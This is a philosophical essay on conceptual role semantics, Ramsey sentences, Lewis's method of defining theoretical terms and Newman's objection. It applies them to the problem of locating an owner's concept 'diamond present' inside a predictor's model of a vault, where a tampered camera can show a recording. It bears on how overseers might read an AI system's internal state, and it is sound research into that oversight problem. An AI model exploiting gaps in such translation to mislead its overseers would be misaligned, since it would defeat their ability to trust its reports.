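| gone, if the lock is intact | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
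| alarm sounds, if gone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| alarm sounds, if gone and the lock is broken | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| alarm sounds, if gone and the lock is intact | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| gone, if the lock is broken and the alarm silent | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.032 |
| gone, if the lock is intact and the alarm silent | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

X matches the owner's concept exactly. The first machine draws every inference she can draw among the three variables, with the same numbers, and it doesn't matter that X is made of atoms. But a match on three variables is easy to get. If the thieves in this machine's model never leave anything in the stone's place, then a variable for whether the weight on the pedestal is gone has all the same numbers. To tell the two apart, we would have to include more of the owner's beliefs, such as that a thief could put a weight where the diamond was.

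Y matches her concept on the links between lock and diamond and between diamond and alarm. It differs on the third, because in the second machine's model the state of the lock still changes the probability of the alarm after we know that the diamond has gone. The machine distinguishes burglars, who break the lock and set off the alarm 95 percent of the time, from employees, who use a key and silence the alarm 80 percent of the time. Four thefts in five are burglaries, so the probability that a theft sets off the alarm is still 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8. When the lock is broken and the alarm is silent, the probability that the diamond has gone is 12 percent in the owner's model and 3 percent in the machine's.

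If a match has to be exact, Y doesn't count as one, even though Y may well be the diamond variable in a machine that knows something about employees that the owner doesn't.

### The holism objection

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in 1992, turned this difficulty into a general objection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of it that runs roughly as follows:

1. The content of a concept consists of the inferences a person is prepared to make with it.
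2. Which inferences she is prepared to make depends on what else she believes.
3. No two people share all their beliefs, and nobody's beliefs stay the same for long.
4. So no two people have the same concept, and nobody keeps a concept for long.

If that were right, the owner and a guard who suspects the staff could not disagree about the diamond, since they would mean different things by the word. It would also be hard to explain how we understand sentences we have never heard before. We seem to work out their meanings from the meanings of their parts, but what people infer from "Cars pollute" depends on more than "cars" and "pollute". Some philosophers accept holism despite these problems. In *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, Rapaport takes the meaning of an expression to be its role in the complete system of expressions.

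Holism is a more serious problem for translation than for communication. People want to question the predictor because it knows more than they do, but if every inference helps determine a concept, then each thing it knows and they don't is a reason to deny that it has their concept.

### Choosing the inferences that count

One reply is that only some inferences make a concept what it is. Having the concept of a tiger might require inferring that a tiger is an animal, but not that it is dangerous. In the vault, we could treat the link between lock and diamond as essential and the alarm as inessential, and then Y passes.

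But a variable for mud would pass as well as Y if burglars leave mud on the floor with the right frequency. Block makes the same point about "cat" and "dog", which end up with the same role if we keep only the inferences that seem true by definition, such as the one from "cat" to "animal", and leave out what we merely believe, such as that cats purr. A longer list of essential inferences would let in fewer wrong candidates, but it may exclude the right one for encoding too much knowledge.

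W. V. Quine doubted that there is any such list. He argued that people can hold on to any statement if they make enough changes elsewhere, and that no statement is safe from revision. The usual answer is that giving up a belief differs from changing a concept, and Chalmers (2011), in *Revisability and Conceptual Change in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism"*, offers a way to tell the two apart. Fred says that all bachelors are untidy. He then meets a tidy unmarried man of 25 and says that the man is no bachelor, because bachelors must be over 30. To find out whether Fred has changed his concept, we ask what he would have said about such a man beforehand. If he would already have denied that the man was a bachelor, then he had an odd concept all along. If he would not have, and he is fully rational, then his concept has changed. In symbols, if E is everything relevant that a rational person learns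 in the meantime, and the content of S stays the same, then

new credence in S = old credence in S given E

This does not require a list of privileged inferences, and it suggests a better way to compare the owner with the second machine. We should ask her how likely the alarm is to sound if the thief works at the vault and has the code. If she says 0.2, she and the machine differ about who steals diamonds, and Y can still be her diamond. If she says 0.8 and sticks to it after thinking it over, they differ about more than who steals diamonds.

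The difficulty is that she has to understand the question. Chalmers admits that such tests take the meaning of some basic vocabulary for granted, as our example did with "lock", "alarm" and "works at the vault". When a machine's extra knowledge consists of facts about variables she has no words for, she has no old credence conditional on E to compare.

### How similar is similar enough?

Block would rather ask how similar two people's meanings are along many dimensions than whether they mean the same thing, much as decision theorists replaced believing and not believing with degrees of belief. The owner's concept and Y would then be very similar, and that might be all we need.

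Fodor and Lepore objected that similarity between concepts cannot replace sameness, because similarity already depends on some concepts being the same. Two people's concepts are similar if they share enough inferences, but two inferences are the same only if they contain the same concepts. The worked example had this problem too, because we had to match the locks and alarms first. One way out is to match all the variables at once, choosing the overall pairing that fits best. Formal techniques exist for defining all the unknown terms of a theory together.

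Some recent evidence suggests that this is feasible between languages. Language models represent words as points in a space, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that "dragon" has almost the same position relative to "serpent" and "monster" in an English space as in a separately built Portuguese one. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a defence of holism along these lines, in which closeness in a space supplies the notion of similarity that Fodor and Lepore found missing. It raises the problem that two words may be near in one space and far apart in another, and describes the reply that practitioners treat meaning as something all such spaces capture to some degree. But English and Portuguese speakers live in the same world with the same bodies. The predictor's relation to us seems closer to another case in *The Representational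 Alignment Hypothesis*, which warns that many ordinary words might need "grue-like" definitions in terms of whatever is fundamental. ("Grue" is a colour word invented by a philosopher that covers green things up to some date and blue things after it.)

Even with a perfect pairing, we have to choose a measure of similarity. Suppose the second machine also has a variable P for whether the alarm system has alerted the police, which happens exactly when the alarm sounds. For each combination of lock and alarm, we can take the difference between the owner's probability that the diamond is gone and the machine's probability for Y or P, then average the differences, weighted by how likely she thinks each combination is. The average difference is 0.023 for Y and 0.020 for P, where 0.020 is the probability she gives to a theft without an alarm. By this measure, her concept of the missing diamond is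 closer to the machine's variable for alerting the police than to its variable for the missing diamond.

Relative entropy, another common measure, ranks the candidates in the opposite order. It gives an infinite penalty to any candidate that rules out something the owner considers possible, as P does with silent thefts. Relative entropy seems the better choice here, but we think so because we already know which variable is the diamond.

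### Meaning in language models

Arguments about language models have revived the role theory. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that eavesdrops on two people's conversation and learns to use "coconut" correctly but could not pick out a coconut. They concluded that a system trained only on text lacks meaning because its words are not connected to things.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that many meaningful words have no such connection. There are no perpetual motion machines, and postage stamps could be made of glass, be too small to see, or, for intelligent ants, consist of a scent. Something is a postage stamp roughly because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts look like, but it has other parts of the concept's role. Piantadosi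 and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a role, and claim only that language models capture some of what human concepts involve. They also argue that nobody can find out what a model means from its architecture, training data or objective, because meaning depends on how its internal states relate to one another.

They argue that text might be enough because people's concepts shape their writing. A system that predicts the writing may therefore recover the concepts, much as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's motion. Their evidence includes a finding that a model trained on text recovers much of the geometry of colour space.

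*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that human roles are themselves grounded in bodily experience and social norms, so a formal match does not give a model's states the same content. In effect, this is a demand for long-arm roles. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that words can bear many interpretations and that only a speaker's intentions select one, and they doubt that language models have such intentions. When Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, for example, her intention determines whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) doubts that inferential role theory applies to these models, since their inferential patterns don't resemble the processing it describes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026),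 the field is split, though the survey it cites dates from 2022. About half of the language researchers who took part agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

Some of this matters less for translation. The owner who asks about the diamond has intentions, even if the machine has none, and the SmartVault's predictor has a camera, unlike the octopus. But Piantadosi and Hill's best reason to expect human roles inside a machine is that human concepts produced the text it learned from. That reason does not apply to a predictor trained only on footage of the vault, because human concepts did not produce the footage.

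## Defining a concept by its place in a theory: Ramsey sentences

The logical device for matching all the owner's concepts at once comes from the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey. The American philosopher David Lewis built on it a general method of definition that can define several words at once, even when we explain each partly through the others, as long as we already understand some of the words in the explanation.

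### A small theory of the vault

Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, divides the words of a theory into T-terms, which the theory introduces, and O-terms, which we understood before the theory. An O-term need not describe anything observable. Rudolf Carnap and others had tried to separate observational words from theoretical ones, and critics asked whether someone wearing glasses still counts as observing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) points out, Lewis can make a sharp division without answering that question, because it depends only on which words we had before a particular theory.

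Suppose the owner introduces two new expressions, "diamond present" and "camera honest", by asserting this theory of her vault:

1. Whenever the camera is honest, the picture shows a diamond exactly when the diamond is present.
2. Whenever the camera is not honest, the picture shows a diamond but the diamond is not present.
3. Whenever the seal on the camera is intact, the camera is honest.
4. At some time, the camera is not honest.

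We already understand "the picture shows a diamond", "the seal is intact", "not" and "whenever", so these are the O-terms. Lewis treats every T-term as a name, here the name of a condition that holds at some times and not at others. Let D be the condition *diamond present*, let H be *camera honest*, and let T[D, H] be the four sentences joined by "and". Lewis calls this the postulate of the theory.

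To get the Ramsey sentence, we replace D and H with variables wherever they occur, which gives T[x, y]. Any pair of conditions that satisfies this formula is a realization of the theory. Then we put quantifiers in front:

∃x ∃y T[x, y]

The Ramsey sentence no longer contains the two new expressions. In words, it is the claim that there are two conditions such that whenever the second holds, the picture shows a diamond exactly when the first holds; whenever the second fails, the first fails too and the picture shows a diamond; the second holds whenever the seal is intact; and the second fails at some time.

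We lose very little by this, because the postulate and the Ramsey sentence imply exactly the same sentences in O-terms. For example, sentences 4, 2 and 3 together imply that at some time the picture shows a diamond while the seal is broken. We can derive the same conclusion from the Ramsey sentence by replacing "camera honest" with "the second condition" at each step.

### From the Ramsey sentence to a definition

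The Ramsey sentence can't tell us what D and H name, because they don't occur in it. Carnap therefore added a second sentence, now called the Carnap sentence:

∃x ∃y T[x, y] → T[D, H]

The Carnap sentence means that if any pair of conditions realizes the theory, D and H do. Together, the Ramsey and Carnap sentences are equivalent to the postulate. Carnap held that the Ramsey sentence contains all the theory's factual content and that the Carnap sentence is true by virtue of meaning. This gave him a way to say which sentences about theoretical things are true by meaning alone, a problem that, as *Rudolf Carnap's 'Theoretical Concepts in Science'* recounts, he had long admitted he could not solve satisfactorily.

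The split also shows why a theory that defines its own words need not be true by definition. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, uses atoms as an example. Suppose we define atoms as the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, which differ from element to element and combine in simple whole-number ratios. Chemists had to discover that something meets all three conditions, because the definition does not guarantee it.

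The Carnap sentence works well if exactly one pair realizes the theory. If no pair does, it leaves open what D and H name, although we say without hesitation that "phlogiston", a word from a failed theory of burning, names nothing. If several pairs do, it implies that D and H name the members of one of these pairs, but not which. Lewis replaces it with explicit definitions:

- D is the x such that, for some y, the pair (x, y) and no other pair satisfies T.
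- H is the y such that, for some x, the pair (x, y) and no other pair satisfies T.

In symbols, with ιx for "the x such that", the first is

D = ιx ∃y ∀u ∀v (T[u, v] ↔ (u = x and v = y))

The owner explains honesty and the diamond in terms of each other, but the definitions are not circular, because neither contains a T-term on its right-hand side.

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, compares this to a detective who tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, and then describes what each of them did. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, we have to conclude that X is Plum. We deduce this identification rather than adopting it to simplify our theory, and Lewis builds an account of how one science reduces to another on the same idea. If the story is also true of Green,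 White and Scarlet, he thinks we would call it false and deny that "X" names anybody. "X" would then be like "the moon of Mars", which names nothing because Mars has two moons. If the story is true of nobody, "X" is like "the moon of Venus". Both phrases still have meaning, because we know what each would name if the facts were different.

Under this strict rule, if the story were true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and also of Green, Peacock and Scarlet, "Y" would name nobody, even though Peacock plays the second part in both cases. The vault's owner might not accept that. If two realizations matched on the diamond and differed only on the camera, she could sensibly take the answer they share.

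### Why only one realization will do

Lewis considers two alternatives for a theory with several realizations. Its T-terms could name the members of one realization chosen arbitrarily, or we could accept that good theories often have several realizations and that their T-terms then name nothing. He thinks both concede too much to instrumentalists, who regard a theory as a device for calculating rather than a description of anything. We seem to understand the words of a true theory without making an arbitrary choice. So he would rather treat a theory with several realizations as a failure, provided theorists can reasonably hope to avoid multiple realizations, and he sees no reason why they can't.

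Lewis requires only that a good theory does not in fact have two realizations, not that it could never have had two. He admits that his claim is partly about how people use language. If scientists learned that several sets of things realized their theory and still called it true, Carnap would be right about how they use their words, and Lewis would be wrong.

John Winnie announced a proof that no scientific theory has a unique realization, but he let some O-terms change their meaning when applied to theoretical things. "Bigger than", for example, could have its usual meaning for tables and another for atoms. Lewis keeps the meaning of O-terms fixed for everything they apply to. With the meanings fixed, a more detailed theory is less likely to have several realizations but more likely to have none.

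Ramsey was less optimistic about explicit definitions, though he set a more demanding standard for them. In *Theories*, Ramsey (1929) imagined a man whose only experiences are of seeing blue, red or nothing, opening and shutting his eyes, and stepping forward or back. A theory explains these experiences by supposing that he moves around a ring of three places. One is always blue, another alternates between blue and red, and the third changes colour by no known law. Ramsey asked whether we could define the theory's terms by the experiences. If "the third place is blue" means that the experiences prove it to be blue, then it is blue only when the man sees that it is. If we define "not blue" in that way instead, the place is always blue except when he sees that it isn't. Ramsey concluded that there was no simple way to reach a single solution, partly because the theory has more degrees of freedom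 than the experiences.

The owner would have the same difficulty if "diamond present" meant "the picture proves that the diamond is present". Lewis avoids this difficulty because his definitions pick out whatever realizes the theory, whether or not anyone can prove that it does, and because his O-terms are not limited to experiences. He says he would not be surprised if limiting them to observations led to trouble with multiple realizations.

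Detectives and chemists can reasonably hope for a single realization, since a detailed story is unlikely to be true of two groups of people by accident. That hope is less reasonable when the candidates are functions of a machine's variables, because there are so many such functions.

### When the theory is common opinion

Lewis extends his method to words like "diamond" that nobody introduced by stating a theory, using the names of mental states as his example. We collect the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour cause one another, keeping only those that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. We treat these platitudes as the postulate and the names of mental states, such as "pain" and "belief", as its T-terms. Pain is whatever state occupies the place of "pain" in the realization.

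Lewis says it is a myth that some genius once introduced these words in a theory, but that it may be a "good myth", meaning that the words mean what they would if it were true. He adopts the view that it is a good myth as a working hypothesis. His one piece of evidence is that many philosophers have found it plausible that the platitudes are true by definition.

When the theory is common opinion, some of its platitudes will be wrong, so Lewis uses a cluster of them, much as Searle did with descriptions, and the postulate requires only that most be true. We also can no longer tell from a word's age whether it is an O-term. Lewis allows that we might correctly define sensations of red by red things and red things by sensations of red, though he adds that nobody could learn both meanings from that circle alone. So anyone searching a machine's model for "diamond" has to choose which words to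 start from.

Someone also has to choose the platitudes. According to *Platitudes and Metaphysics* (2005), philosophers who use this method differ in what they count as a platitude. The strictest count only beliefs that nobody can give up without misusing the word, and the most generous count almost anything people accept about the subject. A strict list may contain too little to single anything out, and a generous one will certainly contain mistakes. Philosophers also have to decide whose opinions count, since the owner and a jeweller would list different platitudes for "diamond".

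*Platitudes and Metaphysics* makes another point that matters for translation: we can search for whatever satisfies the platitudes without believing that they give the word its meaning. Suppose we believe that whales are the only animals that live in the sea, bear live young and do several other things. If biologists find that only animals with a certain kind of DNA do all this, we can infer that whales are the animals with that DNA. This inference is sound even if Kripke is right and "whale" got its referent in some other way. But it works only if the platitudes are at least largely true, whereas for a definition they only have to be what people mean by the word.

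### Searching a machine's model

Lewis gives an example close to our problem. A theory describes a machine by laws of the form "when the machine is in state M₁, this input sends it into state M₂ and produces that output", without explaining what the states are. Later, engineers work out the machine's mechanism. If only one set of mechanical states obeys the laws, those are the states the theory was about. Lewis expects only one set to obey them because a complete mechanical account leaves no other states that could produce the outputs.

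We can do the same with the theory of the vault and an invented machine that has four binary variables:

| Variable | Value 1 | Value 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a | the stone was on the pedestal at midnight | it was elsewhere |
| b | the stone has changed place since then | it has not |
| c | the camera is sending a recording of the diamond | it is sending a live picture |
| e | the seal is broken | the seal is intact |

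The machine has no variable for whether the diamond is on the pedestal now. Each time the diamond moves, it either leaves the pedestal or returns to it, so it is there exactly when a and b differ. We know this because we invented the machine. The search uses the descriptions in the table only to fix the O-terms.

In this model, c can be 1 only if the seal is broken and the stone is gone, so only 10 of the 16 combinations of values are possible. These 10 combinations are the model's states.

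We first fix the O-terms. "The seal is intact" becomes e = 0, and "the picture shows a diamond" becomes "a ≠ b or c = 1", which is how the machine computes the picture. We read "whenever" as "in every state of the model" and "at some time" as "in some state". Then we let x and y range over all functions that assign yes or no to each of the 10 states. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such functions, and so 1,048,576 pairs.

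In the four states where the picture shows no diamond, sentences 1 and 2 require "no" for D and "yes" for H. In the two states where the picture shows a diamond and the seal is intact, sentences 1 and 3 require "yes" for both. In each of the remaining four states, the picture shows a diamond and the seal is broken, and D and H can both be "yes" or both be "no". That gives 2⁴ = 16 pairs. Sentence 4 excludes the one in which H is always "yes", so 15 pairs realize the theory. The table shows some pairs that realize it and some that don't.

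| Candidate for D | Candidate for H | Result |
|---|---|---|
| any one variable or its opposite, such as a = 1 | any | fails |
| a = 1 and b = 0 | any | fails, because it misses a stone that has come back since midnight |
| a ≠ b or c = 1 (the picture shows a diamond) | always yes | fails sentence 4 only |
| a ≠ b | c = 0 | passes |
| a ≠ b and e = 0 | no exactly when the picture shows a diamond and e = 1 | passes |
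| c = 1, or both a ≠ b and e = 0 | no exactly when a ≠ b and e = 1 | passes |

The fourth row is the translation we want. In the fifth, D treats every broken seal as a theft. The pair in the last row gets things backwards once the seal is broken, since it counts the real diamond as missing and the recording as an honest picture. All three satisfy the owner's whole theory. Since there is more than one realization, "diamond present" does not refer to anything in this machine under Lewis's definition.

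Now suppose that x and y can only be functions of at most two of the four variables. In the states where c and e are both 0, the right answer for D depends on both a and b, so D must use exactly those two. The only candidate left for D is "a ≠ b", and the only function that can be paired with it is "c = 0". The search returns this pair, and the owner gets a correct answer about her diamond in every state.

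### What the user has to choose

We got a unique answer only because we limited the search to two variables, and nothing in the owner's theory justifies that limit. Papineau notes that any definition of this kind has to restrict the candidates to natural properties. Physicists have some idea of which properties are natural, but no comparable list exists for the functions of a network's variables. Simplicity is a poor substitute, because it depends on which variables the machine happens to store. If our machine also stored the predicted picture as a fifth variable, the pair in the fifth row of the table would also need only two variables. The search would then return two pairs, and "diamond present" would again name nothing, although the machine would have no more information than before. With no restriction at all, the problem becomes much more general, and philosophers call it Newman's objection.

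We could instead let the theory use more O-terms, the words already understood. If the owner understands "sending a recording" and we have matched it to c = 1, she can add that the camera is honest exactly when it is not sending a recording. Then only one of the million pairs satisfies her theory, even if we put no limit on the functions. But somebody has to find each O-term in the machine's model before the search starts. In the example, we stipulated the matches. In a real predictor, the picture is the easiest to find because it is the output, while "seal" may be as hard to find as "diamond".

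Using only the words that are easy to find causes a different problem. Suppose "the picture shows a diamond" is the only O-term, each sentence except the "at some time" kind describes one state at a time, and any function may be a candidate. The theory then can't distinguish two states with the same picture, so if a function gives them different answers, other functions will fit the theory equally well. If there is a unique realization, D must therefore depend on the picture alone, and a reporter that used it could never report a theft that the picture doesn't show.

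Papineau insists that the words we already understand must include some like "causes", because general statements about which things occur together let in unintended candidates. The owner believes that the camera's honesty affects the picture, and not the other way round. In the fifth row of the table, H is computed from the picture, so a causal version of her theory would exclude it. But to apply that version, we have to know what "causes" refers to in the machine's model.

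The choice of sentences also affects the answer. Suppose the owner believes that thieves always start with the camera, and adds to her theory that the diamond is present whenever the seal is intact. In two of the machine's states, the seal is intact but the diamond is gone, and the picture shows an empty pedestal. No pair satisfies the expanded theory, so one mistaken belief about thieves leaves "diamond present" without a referent. Lewis would let the term refer to whatever comes nearest to realizing the theory, provided it comes near enough. His cluster rule also allows for mistakes, but it is too permissive for a theory this small. If any three of the original four sentences were enough, "the seal is intact" could be D, with "c = 0" as H, because this pair violates only sentence 1.

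Papineau doesn't think we need an exact list of defining sentences. He sorts the accepted sentences about a term into those that definitely help to define it, those that perhaps do, and those that don't. This vagueness is harmless as long as the definite sentences single out one thing and that thing also satisfies all the doubtful ones. Every way of settling the doubtful cases then gives the same referent. He thinks this is the normal situation in science. But sometimes the definite sentences fit several things, as when biologists found that various kinds of DNA segment met the undisputed criteria for a "gene". He would tighten the definition when such a case comes to light.

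When all functions are allowed, the owner's theory has the same problem as the theory of "gene": more than one thing fits it. Her four sentences fit 15 pairs, and the sentence about recordings would settle the choice among them if it were part of what she means. The biologists could see that "gene" fit more than one thing because they could examine the DNA. The owner can see only the picture, which shows a diamond in every state on which the 15 pairs disagree.

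## Newman's objection: pure structure fits almost anything

The mathematician Max Newman described the general form of this problem in a 1928 review of Bertrand Russell's *The Analysis of Matter*. Russell held that we know our own perceptions directly but can only infer the events outside us that cause them. He assumed that similar causes have similar effects, so that relations among perceptions mirror relations among their causes. He concluded that we can learn the structure of the physical world, but not what its things and relations are like in themselves.

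Ketland (2009), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification, II*, illustrates Russell's view with a musical scale. Someone hears seven notes, each higher than the one before. On this view, she can infer that seven things exist outside her and that some relation orders them in the same way, but she doesn't know what the things or the relation are.

Two relations have the same structure if we can pair off the things they relate so that one relation holds between two things exactly when the other holds between their partners. Newman's example was a group of people, some of whom know one another. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between two dots when those people know each other, the drawing has the same structure as the group, although being joined by a line is nothing like knowing somebody.

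Newman objected that if we know only the structure of things, we know almost nothing about them. He wrote that "any collection of things can be organised so as to have the structure", provided it contains the right number of things.

### The proof and a count

In the proof, a relation is a set of pairs. Suppose a structure consists of a set D and a relation R on D, and let X be any set with at least as many members as D.

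1. Assign to each member d of D a member f(d) of X, never using the same one twice. X is large enough for this.
2. Let S be the set of all pairs (f(c), f(d)) for which the pair (c, d) is in R.
3. Then S holds between f(c) and f(d) exactly when R holds between c and d, so the members of X that we used have the required structure.

The same steps work for several relations at once, and for relations among three or more things. But a set with fewer members than D can't have the structure, because some members of D would have no partner. Saying that the world has this structure is therefore equivalent to saying that it contains at least as many things as D has members. The woman who heard seven notes has learned only that there are at least seven things outside her.

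Suppose the vault contains four objects: a gem, a pedestal, a camera and an alarm. All the owner believes about the phrase "heavier than" is that nothing is heavier than itself, that x is heavier than z whenever x is heavier than y and y is heavier than z, and that of any two objects, one is heavier than the other. The relations that meet these conditions are the strict orderings of the four objects. We can choose the first object in an ordering in four ways, the second in three and the third in two, so 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 relations fit her beliefs.

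One of the 24 orderings ranks the objects by weight, another may rank them by price, and most match nothing people would have a word for. The gem comes before the pedestal in 12 of the 24 and after it in the other 12, so the owner's beliefs don't settle whether the gem is heavier. By Lewis's rule, "heavier than" therefore names nothing.

A structure on n objects has n!/s realizations on any n objects, where s is the number of ways to rearrange the objects without changing the relation. For a strict ordering, only the rearrangement that leaves everything in place preserves the relation, so s is 1. If each of four objects points to the next in a ring, the four rotations of the ring preserve the relation, so s is 4 and there are six realizations. There is a single realization only if every rearrangement preserves the relation, as with "is a different thing from". Such a relation holds equally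 between any two objects, so it cannot distinguish the gem from the pedestal.

Newman left Russell with two options. He could keep the claim that we know only structure, but then the claim is trivial except for what it implies about the number of things. Or he could specify which relation has the structure, but then we know more than structure. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, reports that Russell admitted in a letter to Newman that he had been wrong and never returned to the problem. But *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy (2018)* argues that the printed text of the letter lacks a crucial "not". Pashby (2015), in *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman*, argues that Russell already had an answer, because he held that we perceive some relations. That answer takes the second option, because it identifies a relation by perception rather than by structure.

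### The version for Ramsey sentences

A Ramsey sentence is open to the same objection, because it too is true as long as some relations satisfy certain conditions. In Ketland's simplest example, the physicist Max Born is the grandfather of the singer Olivia Newton-John. If we replace "is the grandfather of" with a variable, we are left with only the claim that Born bears some relation to her, which would be true of any two people.

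Most scientific theories also contain words for what people observe, and the usual Ramsey sentence keeps those. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman argued in 1985 that this does little to answer Newman's objection. In a passage that Ketland (2004) quotes in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, they claim that if a theory is consistent, all its purely observational consequences are true, and there are enough objects, then its Ramsey sentence is true as a matter of logic or set theory. They concluded that replacing the theoretical terms in this way "trivializes physics".

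The Ramsey sentence of the owner's theory of her vault is true if and only if, at some time, the picture shows a diamond while the seal is broken. We have already shown that the theory implies this. To prove the converse, pick one such time. Let the second condition, which replaces "camera honest", fail at that time and hold at all others. Let the first condition, which replaces "diamond present", hold whenever the picture shows a diamond, except at the chosen time. All four sentences of the theory are then true. The owner's theory was about a diamond and an honest camera, but its Ramsey sentence states only one fact about a picture and a seal, and could be true of a vault that never held a diamond.

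Ketland turned the claim into a precise theorem. He divides objects into observable and unobservable ones, and he divides relations into observational, theoretical and mixed ones, which link the two kinds of object. The Ramsey sentence replaces the theoretical and mixed terms with variables. A model of the theory is a set of objects with relations on them that make the theory true. It is empirically correct if its observable part has the same structure as the observable part of the real world. It meets the cardinality condition if it has exactly as many unobservable objects as there really are. Ketland proves:

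The Ramsey sentence of a theory is true if and only if the theory has a full model that is empirically correct and meets the cardinality condition.

If the Ramsey sentence is true, there are relations on the real objects that make the theory true, and the real objects with those relations are the model we want. Conversely, suppose we have such a model. Because it is empirically correct, we can pair its observable objects with the real ones in a way that preserves every observational relation. Because it has the right number of unobservable objects, we can pair those with the real ones in any way we like. We then copy the theoretical and mixed relations across, as in step 2 of Newman's proof. These copies are relations on the real objects that make the theory true, so the Ramsey sentence is true.

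The last step requires the model to be full, meaning that the variables that replace the theoretical terms range over every set of objects and every set of pairs, triples and so on. The copied relations are such sets, so the variables range over them too. If the variables ranged over fewer relations, the copies might not be included, and a theory could then get every observation right while its Ramsey sentence was false.

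The original claim by Demopoulos and Friedman is slightly too strong. Ketland's 2009 paper mentions a counterexample by Johan van Benthem, which we can put in terms of an endless row of posts numbered from 0. Suppose a theory consists of the true facts about the posts' order plus three claims: some post is special, post 0 is not, and if a post is not special, neither is the next one. All the theory's consequences about the order alone are true. But no choice of special posts can satisfy the theory, because the last two claims rule out every post in turn, starting from post 0. Ketland proves that such cases need infinitely many objects, so the original claim is correct for a machine with finitely many states.

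### What remains when the observations are fixed

In *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, Zahar (2004) defends the view that a theory's Ramsey sentence contains everything we can claim to know from it. He concedes that replacing every term with a variable, as he thinks Russell mistakenly did, would make the Ramsey sentence trivial. But if we understand the observational terms beforehand and keep them fixed, observations can refute the Ramsey sentence.

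In one of Zahar's examples, a theory states that every F is T and every T is K, where only F and K are observable. We can read this as "whenever the seal is broken, the diamond is gone, and whenever the diamond is gone, the alarm sounds". The theory's Ramsey sentence is equivalent to "whenever the seal is broken, the alarm sounds". This general claim does not follow from any number of recorded cases, since there may be unrecorded ones. So Zahar denies that the Ramsey sentence adds only a tautology to the observations.

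He is right about that, but Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, replies that the objection is that believing a theory's Ramsey sentence is almost the same as believing that the theory fits everything observable, not that Ramsey sentences merely count objects. Anti-realists about science already believe that the theory fits everything observable, and they suspend judgment on the rest. In Zahar's example, what the theory claims about T is lost. If the alarm has also sounded on five occasions with the seal intact, the "gone" condition may or may not hold on each of them, so there are 2⁵ = 32 candidates for it.

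We could keep more terms fixed. Cruse argued in 2005 that mixed terms should count as observational, since a relation such as "part of" holds between a hand and a thumb and also between a blood cell and a molecule. Ketland proves a version of his theorem for this case. The truth of the Ramsey sentence then depends on some facts about unobservable objects, but whatever the theory adds about relations purely among these objects again reduces to a claim about how many there are.

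There is also a limit to what fixed terms can do. Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey equivalence*, imagines a theory on which things are red exactly when they consist of "scarlatineal" particles. The observable facts leave only one choice for the theoretical term, so the theory's Ramsey sentence loses nothing. But by Beth's theorem, if a theory in ordinary first-order logic determines a term in this way in all its models, it also implies an explicit definition of the term in the fixed vocabulary. If the owner's theory did this for "diamond present", she could replace the phrase with a formula about pictures and seals and would not need to look inside the machine.

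Votsis makes a different defence. If we have collections of 133 and 123 physical objects, arithmetic gives the total, 256, in advance, but counting the objects still gives us information about the world. Similarly, he argues, set theory provides every structure in advance, but observation leads scientists to one structure rather than another. The comparison seems to work against him. The total of 256 could be wrong for these particular collections, because someone may have taken an object away, but "some relation on them has this structure" cannot be wrong if there are enough objects. That claim could be wrong only if it were about a particular relation, such as the one that causes our perceptions.

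Demopoulos and Friedman suggested that a background theory determines which relation we mean. Votsis replies, following W. V. Quine, that the terms of the background theory need interpreting too, and so on without end. He concludes that structure is "the most that we can hope for" and that realists can accept this. Perhaps a physicist can, but the vault's owner cannot, because her beliefs fit some interpretations on which the diamond is safe and others on which it is gone.

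Lutz (2017) separates two readings of Russell in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* On the first, our knowledge is what remains when we replace all the non-logical terms of a theory with variables, which amounts to a claim about how many things there are. On the second, our knowledge singles out a structure, so we know how the objects are related but not which objects they are. Lutz regards this second kind of knowledge as far from trivial. Ketland (2009) agrees that if reality already comes with certain distinguished relations, the claim that they have a given structure is substantial.

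A machine is closer to this second reading than the physical world is, because engineers can see which numbers it stores and how it computes them. Even so, structure in this sense doesn't always settle which variable stands for which object. Suppose a predictor has one variable for a diamond and another for a ruby, and thieves, cameras and alarms treat the two stones exactly alike. A translation that swaps the stones preserves every relation among the machine's variables, but it gives wrong answers whenever a thief takes only one stone.

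### Only natural relations

Newman considered counting only real relations and excluding fictitious ones, which are defined only by a list of the pairs they relate. But someone who knows only the structure of the world knows no more about the real relations than about the fictitious ones. He also considered counting only "important" relations, but that would make importance a basic, unanalysable feature of the world, which he thought absurd.

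Ketland believes that structural realists can answer Newman's objection only by reading the Ramsey sentence as "there are natural relations such that …" and accepting that nature itself divides relations into natural and unnatural ones. This reading blocks the proof, because a copied relation may well be unnatural. Stathis Psillos, whom Dewar quotes, objects that we can't tell which relations are natural without knowing something beyond structure. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi proposed adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" instead of limiting the relations. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that their proposal in effect requires the limit they reject.

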